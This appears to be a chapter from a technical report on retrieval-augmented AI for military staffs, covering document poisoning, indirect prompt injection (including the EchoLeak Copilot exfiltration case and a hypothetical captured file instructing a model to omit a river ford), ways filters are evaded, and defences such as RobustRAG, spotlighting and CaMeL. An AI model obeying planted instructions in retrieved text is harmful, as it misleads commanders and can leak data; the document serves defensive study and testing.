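These experiments all assume that the attacker can get text into the collection. The administrator of a doctrine library can make that very difficult for an outsider by allowing only a few named people to add files, requiring a second person to approve each one, and regularly comparing the collection with the issuer's list of publications. In a library of 300 manuals, five extra files would stand out. The main remaining threats are insiders, stolen accounts and errors by the issuer.

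The same controls protect intelligence documents much less. An enemy who deceives a patrol doesn't need an account, because an authorised analyst files the patrol's report through the approved process. The attacker needs to know what question will be asked, but any enemy can guess that a staff will ask where the enemy's reserves are. Rewording questions before searching also helps little. When Zhurekbay and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2, CorruptRAG's average success rate fell by only two points.

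If the model's account can add files to the holdings, its errors can become sources. A safer design stores machine-written summaries in a separate collection, labels them and excludes them from the evidence for later answers.

### Signed provenance

A digital signature lets software confirm that a file came from its stated issuer and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The issuing office computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key. Before indexing the file, the RAG software computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed a safety distance from 100 metres to 10, the check fails.

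Software has to make this check, because claims of authenticity in the text easily mislead a model. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) tested forged entries in a knowledge graph at four levels of quality. GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes accepted forgeries with visible warning signs, and they accepted competent forgeries every time they looked them up with software tools. The most elaborate forgeries also cited reviews and audits that supposedly supported them. A document's statement that a headquarters approved it therefore doesn't prove that the headquarters did.

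A signature covers the file, but not the passages, captions and summaries that software makes from it. Storing the file's hash with every passage lets an administrator trace the passage to that file, and rebuilding the index from the signed files undoes any later tampering with the index. But a valid signature on García's report would have proved only that García had sent it. If an attacker controls a feed that signs its output automatically, the forgeries will have valid signatures too.

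### Weighting passages by source

A system can rank doubtful sources lower instead of excluding them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each passage's similarity score by a weight for its type of source. In a hypothetical example, a forged web page with a similarity of 0.90 and a weight of 0.4 would score 0.36. An official report with a similarity of 0.75 and a weight of 1 would score 0.75 and rank above it.

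The method reduced the retrieval of planted text in a collection of 120 health documents, which is far smaller than most military holdings. Weights are also harder to choose in practice than in a test. One experiment in *ReliableRAG* (2026) gave every genuine Wikipedia passage a credibility score of 10 and every planted passage a score of 1. The result is an upper bound on performance, because a real defender would not know which passages were planted. The other experiment had a model assign the scores.

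Builders could weight intelligence reports by the analysts' grades. This would help against an anonymous post but could make a deception from a trusted source more harmful. A double agent builds a record of accurate reports so that the enemy will believe an important false one, and the weighting would move the false report to the top of the results.

### Looking for anomalies

Filters can also check retrieved passages for signs of forgery. One common sign is high perplexity, which means that a language model predicts the text poorly. Checking for it can catch garbled text, but most planted passages are fluent. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a perplexity filter reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62 to 60 percent.

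Other filters look for groups of suspiciously similar passages. One of these, TrustRAG, cut the same attack's success rate from 62 to 5 percent when each question had several planted texts. But when Zhurekbay and colleagues planted just one per question, again with GPT-4o-mini and Natural Questions, TrustRAG lowered the rate only from 49 to 43 percent, probably because a single forgery has no near-copies for the filter to find.

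Filters' good results in published tests may depend on how researchers made the false texts. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, removed one telltale feature from PoisonedRAG's texts and left everything else unchanged. The search still retrieved 93 percent of them for their target questions, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19 to 76 percent.

False alarms also do harm, because they remove genuine documents. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, RAGuard rejected about 10 percent of genuine documents. If a question retrieves five genuine passages and the errors are independent, the filter will remove at least one about 41 percent of the time. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences, and 12 gave no false alarm rate for the threshold used. A buyer should ask for that rate, measured on the buyer's own documents.

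A third kind of defence, AstuteRAG, has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge. It cut CorruptRAG's average success rate from 84 to 6 percent against GPT-5.2, but only from 77 to 65 percent against the smaller GPT-5-mini. A restricted system can make little use of AstuteRAG, because the method brings the model's own knowledge back into the answer, and the model knows nothing it could check a secret report against.

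### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary RAG, one false passage can affect how the model interprets all the others, for example by stating that they are out of date. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each passage, or small group of passages, separately and then using software to combine the answers.

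Suppose a planner asks which bank of a river the enemy's artillery is on, and the search returns five passages. Four are genuine and place it on the east bank. The fifth is a forgery that places it on the west bank and claims the other reports have been withdrawn. The model answers five times, once from each passage, and the vote is four to one for east. The claim about withdrawn reports has no effect on the other four answers, because the model doesn't see the forgery when it produces them.

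Xiang and colleagues show when a majority vote is guaranteed to resist any forgery, whatever it contains. Counting only the genuine passages, the condition is

*votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > number of planted passages*

In the example, 4 − 0 is greater than 1. The result changes if fewer of the genuine passages contain the answer and the model abstains on the rest:

| Genuine passages with the answer | Genuine passages without it | Planted passages | Vote, east to west | Result |
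|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4–1 | East, guaranteed |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2–1 | East, guaranteed |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1–1 | Tie |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0–1 | West |

The last two rows are common in intelligence work, where often only one patrol or agent has seen the thing in question. A true report can then at best tie with a forgery, and if the only relevant report is false, no genuine report can outvote it. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that useful genuine passages have to outnumber malicious ones, or even a person reading them could not give an accurate answer. The system can at least label such an answer as resting on one uncorroborated report and show the report's grade.

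In practice, few questions have fixed options to vote on, so one version of RobustRAG counts keywords. It keeps the keywords that enough of the separate answers share, and the model writes a final answer from those alone. With the small model Mistral-7B and ten passages per question, this version answered 71 percent of a set of news questions correctly without an attack, slightly more than ordinary RAG. For 38 percent of the questions, the researchers could prove that no single planted passage would make the answer wrong. Depending on the task and version, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

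It also helped newer models in tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, cutting the CorruptRAG attack's average success rate from 84 to 22 percent against GPT-5.2 and from 52 to 11 percent against DeepSeek-V4-flash. With it in place, the attack on GPT-5.2 succeeded most often on HotpotQA, at 33 percent, perhaps because HotpotQA questions usually need facts from two passages.

The method has several side effects in a restricted military system. In the keyword version, the model writes the final answer without any passages in its prompt, so software must add the citations afterwards. The version that combines token probabilities can fall back on the token the model would choose without any documents, which lets parametric knowledge into the answer.

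Voting can also reject correct information. If four old reports rate a bridge at class 80 and a new one lowers it to class 40 after a flood, the outdated rating wins by four votes to one. Software should therefore remove superseded passages before the vote. Voting can also discard exceptions. In the refuelling example, paragraph 4-47 contains only an exception to 4-12, so a model reading it alone would provide little information about helicopters.

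Finally, the votes have to be independent. García invented more than 20 sub-agents, whose reports seemed to support one another. A system that gave each passage a vote would have counted his deception many times. Counting original sources instead might have reduced those votes to one, if the German records had shown that every sub-agent reported through him.

### Why grounding checks miss false documents

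If a system retrieves the forged artillery report and writes, "The battery is on the west bank", with a citation to it, an entailment check passes the claim because the report supports it. Citation recall and citation precision are both 100 percent, and a character-by-character comparison confirms any quotation. These measures depend only on the answer and its cited text, so they would give the same scores if the report were true.

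A less safe system can even get a higher grounding score. If a model disregards the forged report and correctly answers "east" from memory, a grounding check marks the answer as unsupported. A better checker does not solve this, because the evidence that the report is false is outside the report, perhaps in a drone image, another agent's account or the file on the source. Someone has to compare the answer with that evidence, and should do so before anyone acts on an answer that could lead to a strike.

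### Tracing and withdrawing answers

When staff discover a false document, they need to know who has relied on it. This is possible only if the system has kept a log of each question, its time and user, the exact passages in the prompt, the answer and its citations. An administrator can then work through the effects in order:

1. Remove the document and everything derived from it, as for a recalled report, but keep a sealed copy for investigators.
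2. Find every answer whose prompt contained one of those passages, even if the answer did not cite it.
3. Ask those questions again without the document, several times if the model's answers vary, and flag the answers that change.
4. Warn the users who received them, and ask where they used the answers.
5. Repeat the search for any saved answer that later went back into the holdings.

Tracing a false report through summaries filed in the holdings can add a lot of work. Suppose the report was in the prompts for 60 answers, and staff filed five of those answers as summaries. If the system then retrieved the summaries for 30 other questions, 90 answers need checking. The log for those 30 may not list the original report, so each summary needs a stored link to its sources. Copies in emails, printed orders and briefing slides are outside the system, and only the users can find them.

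Sometimes a wrong answer is the first sign of a false document, and nobody yet knows which document caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, which retrieves the passages for the question, identifies those responsible for the wrong answer, and repeats the search until the top results contain no more of them. The search is repeated because another planted text may have ranked just below the first. Checking the whole collection instead would take too much computation and wrongly flag many genuine documents. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to locate the exact words responsible, using the logged question and answer, and leaves removal as a separate decision.

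That separation suits intelligence work, because a planted report is still evidence of what the enemy wanted the staff to believe. Analysts may want to keep the report in a restricted file, regrade its source and re-examine everything else the source has reported, including anything that seemed to be confirmed.

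## Instructions planted inside retrieved documents

Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for cases where a model treats text inside a retrieved document as an instruction. For example, a unit might capture a laptop from an enemy headquarters and load its files into the holdings. One file might contain an instruction for any software that summarises it to leave out a crossing site at a northern ford. If the model follows the instruction, its answer will omit the ford, even if other reports in the prompt describe it.

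Unlike a poisoned document, a planted instruction changes how the system behaves, including how it handles the other passages. A forged report that a bridge is class 80 changes what the system reports about that bridge, and it competes with every genuine report on the subject. A captured file that carries a planted instruction may contain no false statement, so an analyst could check every fact in it and find nothing wrong.

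### Why a model can follow a document

The model receives the builder's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are also tokens, and their effect on the reply depends on training. A passage containing an instruction to give a certain reply can make that reply more probable, just as a report that lists a bridge's load class as 40 makes "40" more probable.

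Databases have a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by passing the form's contents separately, as data that the database will never run. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models don't separate instructions from data in this way, so developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

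Military documents also contain many commands addressed to people. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) warned in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* of "accidental" injection, in which a model acts on text meant for a human reader. If a genuine order tells units to disregard the previous annex, a model might ignore that annex even when the user asks what changed in it.

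### From web pages to an organisation's own files

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the web page a user had open, and it followed instructions on the page that the user could not see. Planted text could also make a model summarise documents wrongly, hide certain sources, or search for evidence to support a false claim. The researchers did not measure how often such attacks would succeed.

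*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw of the same name in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their email and documents. The flaw exposed an organisation's own files. The security company Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions worded like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the search could retrieve that email along with confidential files. The model then followed the instructions and put confidential details in its reply, in a form that made the employee's software send them to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything, and the outsider could also instruct Copilot not to mention the email.

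Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and disclosed it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that the flaw had not affected any customers.

This happened because outside email and internal files shared one prompt in an application that could also send data out. Microsoft's changes reportedly included stripping certain links and images from incoming messages and letting organisations exclude outside communications from Copilot. Reddy and Gujral note that excluding these messages makes Copilot less useful, because some contain relevant information. The changes limit what goes into the model and what comes out, but they don't enable it to separate instructions from evidence.

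### What the main defences guarantee

| Defence | How it works | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | Software labels retrieved text as data | Nothing | Some marks make the text harder for weaker models to use |
| Instruction ranking | Developers train the model to put the builder and user above documents | Nothing | Buyers depend on the developer's training |
| Detection filters | A classifier looks for planted instructions | Nothing | False alarms on genuine documents |
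| CaMeL | A model plans the actions before any document is read | Documents cannot add actions to the plan | The system completes fewer tasks |

A defence without a guarantee can still prevent most attacks. Hines and colleagues used software to insert a special character between the words of a retrieved document, and told the model not to obey any text marked this way. They tested 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised them, marking cut the attack's success rate from about 50 percent to 3.1 percent. Telling the model to ignore instructions in unmarked documents made almost no difference. Encoding the whole document prevented more attacks than marking did, but it made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at its ordinary tasks.

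The models date from 2023 and the attack was very simple. Google's researchers also tested marking, and concluded in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens in phrases that trigger an attack. This suggests that the model does not reliably recognise where the text came from, and the researchers expected marking to work poorly against attacks in some languages. Marking can also interfere with quotation checks, because a sentence copied with its marks no longer matches the stored file. Software has to remove the marks before comparing the two.

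### Instruction ranking and the 2026 figures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections in the company's own tests, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers' success rate therefore fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also used to train Astra, so tests by outsiders are more informative.

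The security company Gray Swan runs one such test. It grew out of a public competition to attack AI agents, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Their co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that an attacker would succeed against that model 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent with 15. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1 and 20.0 percent.

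OpenAI used a larger set of Gray Swan's attacks and measured a success rate within 15 attempts of 27.0 percent against Sol and 8.5 percent against Astra. Sol's rate differed by seven points between the two sets, so Astra's 8.5 percent cannot be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0 percent.

If each attempt on Sol had the same independent 3.1 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38 percent of the time, almost twice the measured rate. The successful attacks are therefore probably concentrated in certain scenarios. A low average success rate can look reassuring even if the model is vulnerable in the particular task that a headquarters needs.

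The results also depend on what the model is doing and how persistent the attacker is. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test, according to VentureBeat. When it controlled a desktop computer, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6 percent after 200 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the newer Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 web browsing scenarios. But when Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of them.

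None of these tests used military documents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages describe attempts in a test, not the probability of a breach in real use. An army that loads thousands of captured files could give an enemy far more than 15 attempts.

### Detection filters

A filter can check documents before the model reads them, or check the model's actions before software carries them out. In Anthropic's 40 coding scenarios, filters on the incoming text reduced the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 13 to 4. But filters vary widely in quality. In a browsing test of the older Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its original safeguards cut the attack success rate only from 8.0 to 7.6 percent, while improved ones cut it to 1.4 percent.

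The email used in the EchoLeak attack got past a Microsoft classifier built to detect prompt injection. David C advises particular caution about filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

False alarms may be a bigger problem with military documents than with office email, because orders consist largely of instructions. A filter that silently removes whatever it flags could discard a genuine order, and an enemy could make a report disappear by inserting a suspicious sentence. A safer design keeps flagged documents out of the prompt but lists them for an analyst to read.

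### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, does not rely on a model to recognise an attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. Suppose an analyst asks the system to summarise today's reports on the northern ford and send the summary to the brigade engineer.

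1. A planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but no documents. It writes a short program that searches for the reports, has them summarised and sends the summary to the engineer.
2. A reading model, which has no tools, summarises the reports.
3. Software runs the program. It tracks which documents each piece of data came from and checks any security rules before using a tool.

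In simplified form:

*plan = f(request, tool descriptions)*

*actions = plan(retrieved text)*

The model that writes the program never reads the retrieved text, so that text cannot change the plan. If a report contains an instruction to send the summary to another unit as well, the program has no step for doing so.

Retrieved text can still affect what happens within the plan. The planted line could make the reading model omit the ford from the summary. If the program includes a step such as "if the reports mention bridging equipment, request a drone flight", planted text could also cause or prevent the flight.

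Security rules can limit some of this harm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system allowed to send email. An injected instruction can make it leak data in a plausible message. CaMeL tracks where data came from, so a rule could stop the system from emailing anything drawn from a secret file.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models. It lowered the success rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In a separate security test, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent.

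That security test shows little benefit from CaMeL for the strongest models, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. But in Anthropic's Gray Swan results, attackers succeeded against the same model 20.8 percent of the time within 15 attempts. CaMeL's main advantage is that its limit on actions also applies to attacks no test has included.

The guarantee can fail when one agent passes work to another. In one experiment, three agents each used CaMeL, and a database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent included text from the database in its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed private data to an outsider. The researchers then built a version that sends instructions and data between agents separately. No attack in their test succeeded against this version, but it lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks by a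 further 3.2 points on average. An army would need a similar separation if an intelligence section's agent passed summaries to an operations section's agent.

CaMeL also makes agentic search harder, because the planning model writes its program before the search returns anything. The model cannot read paragraph 4-12 on refuelling and then follow a reference to another paragraph. The program would need a step that fetches every paragraph citing 4-12.

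CaMeL adds little protection to a system that searches once and only displays an answer. Even without CaMeL, retrieved documents cannot change that system's sequence of actions. An enemy would want to change the answer, and CaMeL allows retrieved text to influence it.

### A closed network

A network with no outside connection would have stopped EchoLeak from sending data to an outsider's server. But documents still enter such a network from captured devices, partners and other databases. Greshake and colleagues noted that planted text can affect even an offline model that retrieves personal files or documentation.

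Suppose an analyst on a closed network asks where the enemy may cross the river. The search returns the captured file, two reports about a southern bridge and two patrol reports about the northern ford. The model follows the instruction planted in the captured file and describes only the bridge. The retrieved documents support every claim in the answer, so the answer passes the citation checks. No data has left the network, but the headquarters may now watch the wrong crossing.

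A builder can check for this kind of suppression by running the question twice, once with every passage and once without those from outside sources. If the ford appears only in the second answer, the system shows the analyst both. This doubles the computation and produces some false alarms, since a model's answers vary anyway. Answering from each passage separately, as RobustRAG does, would also help because the model would not read the planted line together with the patrol reports.

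The planted text could instead alter the summary, for example by making the model describe a confirmed sighting as a rumour. An entailment check might catch this, but if the checker is a language model that reads the captured file, the planted text could influence its output too. It can't influence a character-by-character comparison of quotations in this way, because the comparison does not interpret the text.

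Isolation makes attacks harder because the enemy can't see the system's replies and use them to refine an attack. But many closed networks run open models, which an enemy can download and practise on. Fixes may also arrive late, because the administrator of a closed network has to bring in and install each update, whereas Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for every customer from its own servers.

### Tools and the worst case

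If a system only answers questions, a person reads the result before anything happens. Planted text could directly trigger any tool added to the system. David C advises builders to assume the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He also recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model.

| What the system can do | Possible result of a planted instruction | Safeguard outside the model |
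|---|---|---|
| Display answers | An analyst reads a misleading summary | Show every retrieved passage beside the answer |
| Save summaries | Later answers repeat the omission | Store machine-written text separately |
| Send messages | A unit receives a false warning | Restrict recipients and require approval |
| Task sensors | A drone leaves the real crossing unwatched | Limit flights and require approval |
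| Draft orders | A commander signs an order with the wrong location | Compare locations, times and units with the approved plan |

A planted instruction can do serious harm even when the tool it triggers is not a weapon. If a headquarters has two drone flights a night, one unnecessary flight uses up half that night's coverage. Requiring approval helps only if the approver sees independent evidence, because the same planted text may have shaped any justification the model writes.

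David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. He therefore favours giving a model that processes someone's text only that person's privileges. A model reading a captured file would have no privileges, because the enemy soldier who wrote it has none. Software could enforce this by disabling the model's tools whenever a passage from outside the army enters the prompt. David C also recommends logging inputs, outputs and tool use, because failed attempts to use a tool may be an early sign of an attack. He writes that a task may not suit a language model if the organisation cannot accept the remaining risk.

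Removing the tools prevents the model from following a planted instruction to send a message or launch a drone. The model can still omit the ford from its summary, and an officer who trusts that summary may send the drone to the wrong place. Removing search tools also has the drawback of ruling out agentic search.

An army that needs both captured documents and tools can separate them. A model without tools reads the documents and may return only values in a fixed format, such as a grid reference, a time or a choice from a short list. Software rejects anything else, including free text, before passing the values to the system that tasks a drone. A grid reference cannot contain an instruction, but planted text could still make it wrong, so someone should compare it with other reports before the drone takes off.

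## Testing a system before anyone relies on it

Published error rates were measured on other people's documents, questions and models, so to learn how often its own system is wrong, an army has to ask it questions with known answers and count the errors. The army should set the passing standard before the test, because a tester who has already seen the results can easily choose a standard that the system meets.

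### Fix the task and the tolerable error

The tester starts by writing down who will use the system, with which documents, and for what. "Answer a battalion staff's questions about road movement from 40 current manuals" is narrow enough for a specialist to decide which questions belong, while "Answer questions about doctrine" is too broad to test.

The commander who will accept the risk then sets limits. For the road movement system, these might be:

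- No more than 1 percent of answers may be false or leave out a condition that changes what troops would do.
- No more than 5 percent may contain a claim that its citation does not support.
- The system may decline no more than 15 percent of the questions that the manuals answer.

Without the third limit, a system that declined every question would pass.

### Build the question set

The best test questions are those users have already asked, for example in staff exercises or at a help desk. A person who writes questions with the manual open tends to repeat its wording, which makes the right passage easier for the system to find. Software that generates questions from passages may have the same weakness, though it can quickly produce thousands of questions, as it did for Park and colleagues' doctrine model.

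Generated questions also need screening. The rules in *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2025) reject vague questions, questions with phrases such as "according to the text", and answers that the text does not fully support. A tester should not apply the last rule to the whole set, because it would remove every unanswerable question.

A full set contains at least these types, shown here with examples from earlier sections:

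| Type | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | How far apart must convoy vehicles keep on unpaved roads? | Answer 100 metres and cite the 2025 edition |
| Unanswerable | What is the recovery vehicle's load class, when no document gives it? | Abstain and list the collections searched |
| Superseded | The convoy question, with the 2019 edition also in the holdings | Answer from the edition in force on the date in question |
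| Conflicting | Which bank is the battery on, when two current reports disagree? | Give both reports with their grades |
| False premise | Which paragraph lets crews refuel beside stored ammunition? | Correct the premise |
| Multi-document | Can the vehicle cross, when its class and the bridge's are in separate documents? | Combine the two and cite both |
| Seeded false text | What class is the bridge, when a forged report raises it? | Show the source and any genuine report that disagrees |
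| Seeded instruction | Where can the enemy cross, when a captured file contains an order to omit a ford? | Include the ford |

For each test question, a specialist writes the expected answer in advance, with every condition it must include and the paragraphs that support it. Forged files planted for the test belong only in a sealed copy of the holdings, so that nobody later mistakes one for a real report. The tester should also ask each question that involves a forgery with the forged file removed, to see whether the file changed the answer. If a forgery is the only evidence on a point, the expected answer is labelled as uncorroborated.

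Each type needs its own score, because an average can hide a dangerous weakness. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of models on military rules, the strongest models scored above 93 percent in most categories but did consistently worse on questions about the treatment of detainees and prisoners.

### Run the questions with and without retrieval

The tester asks the complete system the questions, then asks the same model without any documents, and finally asks the model with the right passages placed in the prompt by hand. Suppose the scores are 85, 60 and 95 percent. Retrieval then adds 25 points to what the model could answer from training, and better search could add up to 10 more. The model still gets 5 percent wrong even when given the right passages.

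*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025) reports that retrieval improved accuracy by 11.9 percent for GPT-4o and by 23 percent for a smaller DeepSeek model. Putting the full documents in GPT-4o's prompt barely helped, so a builder who plans to do this with a long-context model should test it before relying on it.

The closed-book run, in which the model answers without the documents, matters most for public doctrine. A model that matched the best *ARMOR 2025* scores on a unit's questions could score well even if the search returned nothing useful, and its errors would appear only after a rule changed. For secret reports, the closed-book score should be close to zero. If it isn't, the questions are probably too easy to guess.

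### Score correct and grounded separately

Two specialists score each answer without knowing which run produced it. They decide separately whether it is correct and whether its citations support it. Here are invented results for 200 answers:

| | Citations support the answer | Citations do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 170 | 14 |
| False | 10 | 6 |

Of the system's answers, 92 percent are correct and 90 percent are supported by the documents it cites, but only 85 percent are both. Ten answers are false despite good citations. These point to outdated or forged documents, a problem that a better model would not fix. Another 14 answers are correct but unsupported, and may have come from the model's training.

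An answer that omits a required condition counts as false, even if every sentence in it is true. A language model can do a first round of scoring, but the checkers described earlier make too many mistakes to decide whether a system passes.

### Find the stage that failed

For every wrong answer, the tester uses the log to follow the right text through the system. The text may have been missing from the holdings or out of date, the search may have missed it, or the re-ranker may have dropped it. If it reached the prompt, the model used it incorrectly or not at all. The earliest failure should be repaired first.

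*RAGalyst* (2025) scores retrieval separately and includes a set of documents on military operations. Seven embedding models put the needed passage among the first ten results for 85 to 94 percent of the questions on that set. BGE-M3, which the Brazilian Air Force system uses, reached 91 percent. At that rate, the search fails to give the language model the needed passage for about one question in 11.

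Losses at each stage add up. Suppose the needed document is current for 98 percent of questions, the search finds the passage for 90 percent, and the model reports it faithfully for 95 percent. If the stages fail independently, the share of questions that get through all three is

*0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.84*

A model that never misread a passage would raise this only to 0.88, while a perfect search would raise it to 0.93.

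The stages may not fail independently. An oddly worded exception can be both hard to find and easy to misread, so the same question may fail at two stages. With these three rates, the true share could be from 83 percent, if the failures never overlap, to 90 percent, if they overlap completely. A tester can avoid assuming independence by measuring each rate only on questions that passed the earlier stages. Multiplying those rates then gives the exact share for the test set.

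A more serious problem is that many answers can become wrong at once. A flood may make ten bridge ratings wrong on the same night. If 98 percent of documents were current the week before, that figure would then be far too high for questions about bridges.

### Ask enough questions

If a system answers *n* questions without an error, the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is

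*1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

A system that answers all 17 questions correctly could still have an error rate of about 16 percent. To claim a rate below 1 percent, the tester needs 299 questions without an error. The table gives the number of questions needed if the tester allows one or two errors.

| Claimed error rate | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
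| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the column before starting. Someone who plans 299 questions, finds an error and carries on to 473 gives the system a second chance that the calculation does not account for. A test that allows no errors will also reject many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 percent would answer 299 questions without an error only 22 percent of the time.

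These numbers hold only if the questions are a random sample of what users will ask. Fifty questions about the same paragraph provide little more information than one. Asking one question ten times shows how much the answers vary, but it doesn't count as ten questions. If the set contains only 30 questions about superseded rules, a perfect score on them supports a claim that the error rate for that type is below 10 percent, no matter how many questions are in the full set.

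The calculation does not work for planted text, because an enemy will not choose attacks at random. A perfect score against 299 planted instructions applies only to those instructions.

### Test again after every change

Approval applies to one combination of model, prompt, search settings and documents. A provider may update a hosted model without the army requesting it, so the contract should fix the version or require notice of changes. Adding a manual can also make answers about other manuals worse, because the prompt has room for only a few passages and those from the new manual can displace the ones needed.

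The Brazilian system can change during use. When a user rates an answer badly and adds a comment, the software turns the comment into a standing instruction, and later prompts can include up to 15 of these. In one trial, a reviewer asked for target descriptions in numbered lists, and the model adopted the format within two turns. A request for shorter answers could take effect just as quickly and lead the model to omit conditions when it states rules. An administrator should approve each instruction and rerun the tests before the instruction takes effect.

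After each change to the system, the tester compares the old and new results question by question. If a new model corrects 12 answers and spoils 12 others, the total score stays the same, but the new errors may be more dangerous than the errors it fixed. The tester should also add some new questions each time, because the builder will have tuned the system on the old ones.

### The Brazilian Air Force pilot

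Dantas and colleagues tested their system against four image analysts of the Brazilian Air Force, two officers and two enlisted, each with at least four years' experience. The test had ten multiple-choice questions on electromagnetic waves and antennas, and the analysts could consult the manual. The researchers ran the same test on three models, first asking for a justification of two to four lines and then for only the letter of the answer.

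| Who or what answered | Correct out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42 |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, letter only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, with justification | 8 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, letter only | 8 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, with justification | 8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, letter only | 7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with justification | 5 | 7.4 |

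The system matched only the lowest of the four analysts' scores, which averaged 9.5, although the paper's abstract claims that it "matches the human score". The abstract's time of 7.1 minutes is for Qwen's letter-only mode, which gives an analyst no reasoning to check. When Qwen also gave justifications, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the analyst who got the same score.

A score of eight out of ten also has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 44 to 97 percent, so the system could be poor or excellent. Dantas and colleagues suggest that Llama dropped from 7 to 5 because an early mistake in a justification makes a small model more likely to choose the wrong option, but the two modes also used different randomness settings, and a difference of two questions could easily be chance.

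The most important omission is a closed-book run, in which the models answer without the manual. Waves and antennas are textbook physics, which was probably in all three models' training data. If Qwen had also scored 8 without the manual, the test would give no evidence that retrieval helped. Even a closed-book score of 6 would not settle whether it helped, because a two-question difference would often arise by chance.

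The analysts also wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the task's mental demand at 6.0 out of 7. They have not yet repeated the task with the system, so nobody knows whether it would make their work easier or their reports better. Dantas and colleagues describe the results as indicative and have designed the follow-up test.

### A chatbot for Air Force regulations

The US Department of the Air Force has more than 11,400 regulatory publications. Mahawar, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Air Force Policy and Logistics Compliance*, describe a small chatbot for answering questions about them. Most of the team were high-school students, working with an Air Force officer and two university researchers.

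One test of the search used 17 questions about the plain text, tables and images in a single manual. It was scored by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question 1 point if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/3 if it comes third, then averages the points. The best embedding model scored 0.418, and re-ranking raised this to 0.528.

A search that always ranked the right passage second would have a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5, and so would one that ranked it first for half the questions and missed it for the rest. If the model receives five passages, the first search always supplies the right one, while the second fails to for half the questions. Recall at 5 would have been more informative because it measures how often the right passage is among those five.

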